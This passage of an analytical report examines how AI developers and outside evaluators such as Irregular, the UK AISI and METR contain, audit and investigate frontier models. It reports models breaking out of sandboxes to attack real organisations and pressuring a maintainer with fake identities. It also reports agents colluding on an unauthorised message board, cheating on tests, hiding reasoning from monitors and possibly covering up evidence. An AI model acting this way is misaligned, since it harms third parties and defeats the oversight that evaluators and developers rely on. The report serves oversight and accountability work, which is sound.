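| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
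| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| Late July | Irregular tells all affected developers, by its own account |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its breach |
| 18 September | Google confirms its breaches after a report in *The Wall Street Journal* |

Neither of the first two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. A breach that both the developer and the testing firm miss may therefore stay hidden, as the January one did for about seven months.

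### Who set up the environment and who could have tested it

Irregular built the evaluations in all four Anthropic cases. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines had it. Anthropic attributed the mismatch to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and said neither side knew about it before the July review.

The companies have not explained exactly what they misunderstood. Irregular allows internet access in some tests because real attackers use the internet, so Anthropic may have assumed a stricter setting than Irregular had applied. But Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that "the isolation guards were not set up as they were intended", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. That suggests Irregular made a mistake, in addition to the poor communication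 with its customer.

Either company could have discovered that the test had access to the internet. Irregular could have tried to reach the internet from its own machines. Anthropic could have done a trial run, or read the early transcripts closely enough to notice replies from real websites. Anthropic said that checking every internet route beforehand and watching the logs live could have prevented the breaches or made them less likely.

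Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations. Each run behind Anthropic's four incidents took the model roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a single run could take up much of the schedule. Lahav blamed time pressure as well as human error. A contract that allows three days for the whole job leaves little time to test the sandbox first.

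Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admitted that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs ended.

Meta's statement blamed Irregular for the error, although Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full retrospective. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew about the breaches and had worked with its partner on changes to the testing. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that Google saw no need to announce the breaches, because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped by itself each time. If Irregular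 told Google in late July, Google had known about the breaches for at least seven weeks when it confirmed them.

Google's reasoning is weak. Gemini stopped only after it had entered the systems. Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript. Anthropic concluded that the first stop may have been luck. Gemini may be more reliable, but three stops are not much evidence, and tests still need a closed network even if the model tends to stop by itself.

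Irregular acknowledged that it had unintentionally left internet access available and had failed to notice that a fictional company's name matched a real web address. It said the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic said that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. A network setting shared by several scenarios could explain part of the difference, but Irregular's account focuses on the matching name, which doesn't explain the malicious package. The number of scenarios matters to Irregular's other customers, who need to know which of their own runs to search. SC Media's commentary proposes that every test leave a record of its configuration, so that the firm can answer this question months later.

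### The UK institute's runs: internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different failure in the same month. Its staff had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models internet access so that they could download tools, so a check for open connections would have found only access that AISI already knew about.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer (someone who approves changes) to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no harm from these actions but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented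 it.

AISI missed the second and third checks. It had not told the agents to stay away from real people and organisations. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge appear solvable only by going beyond the task. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation, so the alarm came from its general security monitoring on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then did well on the fourth check, ending every run and isolating the machines within an hour.

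AISI also made the original decision to allow internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and said it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Anthropic said it stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, but Mythos 5 was attacking real targets from AISI's machines between 25 and 28 July. The most likely explanation is that the halt did not cover AISI's work. Anthropic later described its external pause as applying to pre-release models, and it had already published Mythos 5's safety documentation. Whatever the reason, Anthropic could have closed this gap by listing every organisation with a reduced-safeguard model and contacting all of them on the first day.

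### What changed

Anthropic had resumed external cyber evaluations by 31 August. It asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. It connects only to the model's API, and somebody verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester has the model examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.
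- The tester confirms that the challenge has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for one outside the limits.
- The prompt states the permitted targets and actions. It gives instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment that may be false.
- The tester monitors the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes outside the limits, the monitor alerts a human and ends the exercise.

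If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. This is the only practice that explicitly involves a joint decision, and it addresses the situation AISI faced.

Anthropic's own experiments support monitoring more than just a model's reasoning. One set of its monitors, which read the chain of thought after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Network records would also have shown traffic to real addresses, regardless of the model's reasoning.

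Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and created a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to agree on each test's setup with the customer in writing and to publish a white paper on best practices. It also wants a process for rechecking fictional names before every run, because people keep registering new web addresses. Monitoring will be harder to improve, because a hacking test is full of activity that ordinary security software would flag. Irregular says the breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps.

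AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it reported tighter internet access controls, live monitoring and changes to its test design, and said it could resume most evaluation work. Other testers could search their past runs without waiting for a developer. METR said on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its evaluations.

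### Whether each check now has an owner

Anthropic's practices assign some checks clearly and leave others open.

| Check | Owner under Anthropic's published practices | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | The tester runs the escape attempt | Who verifies the settings before each evaluation |
| Authorised targets | The tester confirms that the challenge has a solution | Who writes the limits into the prompt, and who checks fictional names |
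| Live monitoring | The tester | Whether Anthropic also watches |
| Stop authority | The tester's monitor ends the run | Which person responds, and when Anthropic cuts off the model |
| Incident notice | Nobody | Who tells whom, and how soon |

Anthropic and the outside tester should agree on which of them writes the prompt, and the other should compare it with the actual environment. Because Anthropic wrote the practices for outside testers, a tester could reasonably assume that it is responsible for everything in them. That would work for the network settings, which the tester controls, but it works less well for the prompt, since the false statement about internet access in the July cases came from Anthropic's own prompts.

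The most serious omission is how quickly to report incidents. Anthropic told Irregular about the breaches three days after identifying them, and until then Irregular had no reason to warn its other customers. Irregular has called for clearer ways for organisations to share information, but Anthropic's published practices set no deadline, though private contracts may contain one. A simple rule would require each party to tell the other within a day of finding a suspected breach, and require the testing firm to warn every customer that used the same environment.

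The practices also apply only to pre-release models. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing companion rules for partners with access to Mythos 5, the model behind most of the AISI incident.

Governments have so far offered only advice on containment. On 16 October, US agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on securing sandboxes. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. In August, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Until such rules exist, the developer and the testing firm have to assign the checks that are still unassigned themselves, before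 the first run.

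## Examining a developer's risk reports and incident records

A developer's claim that its model is acceptably safe rests partly on tests and partly on how the company trained the model, how its staff use it and what its monitoring has caught. The evidence on those last three points is mostly in the developer's own files. Some developers now write a risk report, which sets out the whole argument and the evidence that a model's risks are acceptably low. The auditor then has to judge the developer's argument.

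METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026, and its published reviews show the method in some detail.

### Restating the argument and tracing its evidence

The reviewer first restates the developer's claims, because gaps between argument and conclusion are easy to miss in a long document. Anthropic's August 2026 report runs to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, two of which have four parts each.

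METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), reduced Anthropic's case about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to nine possible routes to sabotage and three general claims for why all nine were unlikely. One route was for the model to poison its successors' training data. One of the claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that Anthropic had not specified which tasks counted as complex. For example, recognising a test and behaving well during it may be simple enough for the model to do without writing down any reasoning.

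The reviewer then traces each claim to its evidence. METR judges separately whether the report presents enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees with the claim. Separate judgments are useful because a badly argued claim can still be true. METR also grades its objections as minor, significant or critical, and uses "critical" only for those that would make it reject the report's conclusion.

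To examine a risk report properly, the reviewer needs material that the public doesn't get. For the 2025 review, Anthropic supplied an unredacted report, a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier assessments, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on how autonomously the model could act.

Existing documents don't answer every question, so METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that its own conclusions would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one. The assumptions included these:

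- Nobody had trained the model to silently reduce a relevant ability.
- The chain of thought that METR saw was raw.
- No version of the model had deliberately failed tests during training.

METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, since they might notice a false one. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on Slack, but METR had interviewed only one person when it published. That person's account matched the checklist, which is some reassurance, though one employee cannot know everything on a list that long.

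Looking for missing evidence is the hardest part of a review. The reviewer must ask what records would exist if the developer's claim were false, and whether anyone looked for them. In 2025 METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents, because the reliability of a statement that nobody has found a serious incident depends on how thorough the search was.

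An auditor can also find gaps in a developer's search by asking about it. METR's second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), examined Anthropic's scan for training environments that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those by hand, which removed most of METR's concern.

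### What the five reviews found

| Review | Non-public evidence | METR's conclusion | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal critique, checklist answers, one staff interview | Risk is low, but some reasoning about hidden goals is overconfident | Anthropic corrected a statement about training and revised the report |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Risk is very low but not negligible | Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections |
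| May 2026: automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Supplement on a staff survey and internal monitoring | Risk is very low, but the report doesn't establish it | METR expected two corrections |
| October 2026: misalignment section of the August report | Internal version of the report only | Risk is low, with doubts about method | METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments |
| November 2026: automated research section of the August report | Private report, data on unreleased models, staff interviews | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold | Anthropic promised its own analysis |

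The first review led to the clearest correction. Anthropic initially indicated in its checklist answers that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model punished for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down and still act on them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later published information on the subject alongside another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

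Over the exchange, METR's objections fell from 17 minor and six significant to nine minor and three significant. METR still could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but wrote that its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without major incidents. It was unsure about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, because Anthropic had not examined in depth whether the model recognised those tests. METR also cited its own time-horizon measurements, in which it had found 19 runs where Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not used identical software or checks for the two models.

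Private answers could also give METR new doubts. Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6's published score on them was probably too high. METR worried slightly less about the model's ability to act covertly but became slightly more suspicious that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

### The May 2026 review and the survey of 16 employees

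METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gave the most critical verdict. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Because the model had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

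Five of the 16 participants did not initially choose "unlikely". Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR had only summaries of the follow-up conversations and saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it noted that employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

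The survey would have been weak evidence even with 16 clear answers. The lowest option was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it near zero. The survey's introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

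METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had argued that AI could not fully automate its research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation. If models ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction, the risks Anthropic described could still arise.

METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a risky field of research. Evidence from public use is available only after a model is released. If METR had reviewed the same argument before release, it would probably have asked for much more information, and might have rejected the conclusion if Anthropic had not supplied it.

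METR wrote a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would revise the February report to acknowledge the employee who never directly answered and to describe the software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. The second version reached the same overall verdict because these corrections would describe the survey more accurately without making it stronger evidence. When METR (2026) announced the review on 8 May, it still expected the changes, so it is unclear whether Anthropic made them.

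### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is notes. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, because they used only the internal version of the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. Reviewers who see only one document can find bad reasoning, but they would probably have missed the 2025 error about training, which was discovered only because METR asked for details that were not in the report.

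A review also gives no assurance about sections the reviewer doesn't read. METR approved other sections of the February report but did not review those on chemical and biological weapons. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it retroactively changed its rating for the risk from known kinds of these weapons. An outside reviewer might also have missed the gap.

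METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), went much deeper. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. These estimates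 are too uncertain for 1.97 to show that the speedup was below two, and the public wording made the result sound clearer than it was.

METR drew on an 11-week investigation, for which Anthropic supplied scores for unreleased models, estimates of their progress and interviews with researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

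Employees using the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This figure deserves less weight because it came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had warned in May that people are poor judges of AI's effect on their own work. The measured doubling is also far smaller, so either the employees overestimated the benefit or most of it did not lead to better models.

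Outsiders can check little of this. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the official review and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

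In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help competitors go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy.

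### One assessment of four companies

A review of a single developer's report covers only the risks at that company. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a wider review, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

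Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could publish, but the public report did not need their approval.

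METR organised its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months.

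Between February and April, METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI tools, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The median respondent reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, but METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect was this large. A survey of 349 people gives a steadier median than one of 16, but the larger sample doesn't correct for people being bad at estimating this effect.

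A serious weakness of the assessment was that any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. All four stayed, but a company with alarming evidence could have dropped out, leaving readers with a reassuring report on the other three. METR also acknowledged that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced such decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't assume that a company has no problems because the report mentions none.

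### Which findings needed both sides

The conclusion covering all four companies is the clearest joint result in this work. Each company could have assessed its own agents, but none could inspect the other three companies' internal models and safeguards. METR had none of this material until the companies supplied it. Without METR, the companies could have pooled their evidence only by showing commercial secrets to competitors.

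The correction about training pressure is less clear-cut. Anthropic held all the records and could have found the error alone, but did not until METR asked. The same applies to the employee who never directly answered the survey question, since Anthropic had conducted the follow-up itself. METR helped by providing a sceptical reader with no reason to prefer the reassuring answer, but a developer with a capable internal review team could do either check itself.

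Anthropic could also have calculated the figure of 1.97, which came from its own data. But deciding whether 1.97 counts as crossing a threshold of about two requires judgement, and Anthropic had an interest in the answer. An independent auditor could change that finding as well as make it more credible, so the case for involving both parties is stronger for the judgement than for the arithmetic.

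### How to investigate an incident

A risk report makes a general argument about what a model is likely to do, while an incident investigation has to explain something a model did. On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate incidents. According to the summary in METR's *Updates*, the proposal covers the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might require, and how investigators should share their findings.

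1. **Secure the records.** The developer preserves its logs and identifies every run in which the same thing could have happened.
2. **Reconstruct the actions.** The investigator combines the model's commands with network records and, if possible, the victim's own logs.
3. **Find out what the model knew.** The raw chain of thought may show whether it believed the target was real or knew it was breaking a rule.
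4. **Test explanations.** The developer reruns the same version of the model from points before the incident, and the investigator changes one detail at a time.
5. **Look for the origin.** The investigator examines the training data and rewards for anything that could have taught the behaviour.
6. **Publish the findings.** The report states what the investigator saw, what it could not get and which conclusions remain uncertain.

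The first step is easy to underestimate, as Anthropic found when its first search for breaches in its cyber tests missed the one from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts.

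The wider search found all four known incidents again, which shows that the method can work, but four is a small number for estimating how many it might miss. An outside investigator could plant artificial transcripts and count how many the search finds. Missing logs would be harder to deal with. In October METR warned that AI systems may begin to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their recording tools as critical security infrastructure.

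The third and fourth steps often require cooperation even when the outsider ran the test. The UK AI Security Institute had the transcripts of its July incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic had the model and knew how it had been trained. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examines one main transcript in depth and then the other eight. Anthropic published it on 23 October alongside an independent report on the institute's website, so readers can compare two accounts of the same behaviour.

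### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). During those four days, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not linked them to the attack. A complete investigation therefore needed evidence from a third party as well as from the developer and the auditor.

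On 26 August, OpenAI and two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* drew on OpenAI's internal records. OpenAI had meant to isolate the roughly 1,200 agents it was running in a cyber evaluation from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents, or 58%, joined the attack.

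These numbers show that the behaviour wasn't confined to a few faulty copies, but not why about 500 agents stayed out. It is much better news if an agent considered the plan and refused than if it never heard of the plan, and telling which happened requires reading the individual transcripts.

The agents' motive is less certain than their actions. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. METR was right to word this cautiously, because it could read what the agents wrote but could not observe their aims directly. As it had argued about Opus 4 in 2025, a model can learn to act on a goal without putting it into words. An agent may also write messages to persuade other agents, so the messages do not necessarily record its own reasons.

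The same evidence supports more alarming readings. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, he says, were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim for complete control. His comparison concerns the sequence of events, so it is compatible with METR's view of the motive. Agents trying only to understand a scoring system can still break into another company's computers. However, the records describe one episode and cannot establish how often similar agents would go further.

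Transcripts are also poor evidence of where a tendency came from. The investigator would have to examine the training run, which is the kind of work Apollo Research wants outsiders to do routinely. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than a third party could learn. But it argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, takes different skills from building models. An outside group could develop those skills by working with several companies, and could report its conclusion without revealing the developer's secrets. Apollo, which sells such evaluations, acknowledges that the plan works only if such reviews become normal practice across developers.

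The July attack strengthens the case for looking beyond the final checkpoint, the version of a model that the developer intends to release. A standard test of that checkpoint puts one copy in a sandbox with no other agents to recruit, so it would have missed the collaboration that METR found unless the tester had thought to run a large group of agents and watch for contact between them. Such a test also starts too late to prevent harm by earlier checkpoints, which the developer already runs in its own evaluations. And if training has taught the model to hide a tendency, the final checkpoint may behave well while the training records and earlier checkpoints still contain signs of the problem. METR staff have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI to test the systems that monitor internal agents, and found weaknesses at both.

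## Reporting findings and the checks that were not done

Reporting an audit's findings is a joint task whenever the report relies on the developer's private records. The auditor draws the conclusions, but the developer controls whether the public may see the evidence for them. For example, because of Anthropic's redactions to METR's November findings, readers could check little of what METR concluded.

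Readers also need to know what the auditor never saw. A good report distinguishes redactions from scope limitations, which are restrictions that kept the auditor from evidence it needed. A scope limitation weakens the auditor's conclusion, but the conclusion may still be sound if the evidence was only redacted for readers.

### The negotiations of October 2026

OpenAI's older contracts required testers to submit every publication to the company for written approval, according to excerpts reprinted in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under the excerpted terms, the outputs of any model still unreleased on the planned publication date were confidential. The contract's own terms were also confidential, so a tester could not freely tell readers how the contract had limited its report.

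In September 2026, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

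The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text. It redacts confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

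These replies don't contradict much of the original account. Anthropic's denial is about "all" of its discussions, so the account could still be true of some. OpenAI could give up approval of the full text and still redact much of it. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator needs the developer's consent to publish confidential information. But the talks had some effect, because two days after the Reuters article Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's reports.

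Newer evaluators may get less favourable terms. Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, but the two had not settled how Faculty would report its findings. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it will both pay for the work and approve the report.

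### Tools for controlling what a report reveals

**Advance review** lets the developer read a draft before publication. It can then correct errors and spot secrets the auditor didn't recognise, but it can also press for gentler wording. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also disclosed that, in drafting and redacting, they took account of the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

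That disclosure is unusually candid. A ban on vetoes would not remove the pressure it describes, because an auditor who wants access to the next developer has a reason to be tactful about the current one.

**Redaction by category** lets the developer remove only the kinds of information listed in the contract. A narrow list protects the auditor much better than a general right to remove confidential material, because nearly everything an embedded auditor learns is confidential.

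**A right to describe redactions** lets the auditor tell readers what kind of evidence is missing and whether it matters. An auditor can also do this for a report the developer wrote. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report, compared the redacted and unredacted drafts, and judged the redactions justified on balance.

Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but not where the writer left evidence out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic had no specific redactions for METR to assess in that section, but that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude this evidence. An auditor's right to comment on redactions should therefore also cover omitted evidence.

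**Company attestation** is a formal statement by the developer that something its staff told an auditor is true. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's attestation.

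The rule protects OpenAI from an engineer's faulty memory, and it commits the company to the statements it confirms. But OpenAI can refuse to confirm an awkward fact, and asking for confirmation may reveal who spoke, especially when few employees have permission to talk. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Financial auditors collect written statements from management, but under International Standard on Auditing 580, such statements are not sufficient evidence on their own. AI auditors should treat a developer's attestations the same way. If a developer attests that no model attempted subversion, the auditor still needs logs to support that claim.

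**Delayed disclosure** gives the developer time to repair a flaw before attackers read about it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "responsible disclosure periods" among the protocols for its pilots. The EU code's limit of 30 business days, with exceptions, would be a sensible model for them. Delay does little to protect trade secrets, which may stay valuable for years. A long delay can also make a finding useless if the developer has replaced the model by then.

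An auditor can give an unredacted copy of its findings to a board committee, which can then question management about the full evidence. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on findings that the public cannot read, but the public will have no way to tell whether it has done so.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

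| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the report | METR decides, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions in two reports | Transluce has editorial control |
| What the developer may redact | Information in narrow, preset categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
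| What the auditor may tell readers about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Notable further restriction | The rest of METR's staff stay isolated from the work | Information from employees needs attestation or independent proof | No published results on internal-only models |

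METR has the strongest publication rights of the three. Infobae reports that METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The earlier Reuters report on METR's access described customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as material to redact, but Infobae lists them as exceptions to what Anthropic's staff may share with METR. If Infobae is right, METR may never see some of this material, which could affect its conclusions as well as what it can show readers.

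In its pilot with OpenAI, Apollo Research has wide freedom to explain what it could not do. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's consent to it as essential to the pilot. One report will cover training incentives, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and detectability. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess. This improves on the 2025 excerpts, which made the contract confidential. But OpenAI can still redact the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, so readers may get a detailed account of the audit's limits and little evidence.

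Transluce's bar on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. If an internal model deceived users far more often than the released models did, the committee would learn this, but the public would see only the milder results and might reasonably assume they described OpenAI's models in general.

Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it mentions this right in connection with redactions. Using the right for an internal model might also hint at the result the agreement protects. Under the 2025 excerpts, an unreleased model's outputs lost their special protection once OpenAI released the model. Transluce's published terms have no such provision, and adding one would at least give the restriction an end date.

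Transluce's plan to publish its access requests and OpenAI's answers is the best idea in any of the three agreements. Readers can then tell a check that Transluce never thought of from one that OpenAI prevented. The list will be most useful if each entry also gives OpenAI's reason and the date, since data that arrives in the last week of the audit may be nearly as unhelpful as a refusal.

### The case for redaction and the case against it

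Security is a strong reason to redact some details. A report that explains how to defeat a safeguard can help people misuse the model, and a full transcript from a chemical-weapons test may contain the dangerous answer. Readers rarely need these details to understand a conclusion, so the auditor can describe the test and its result without them.

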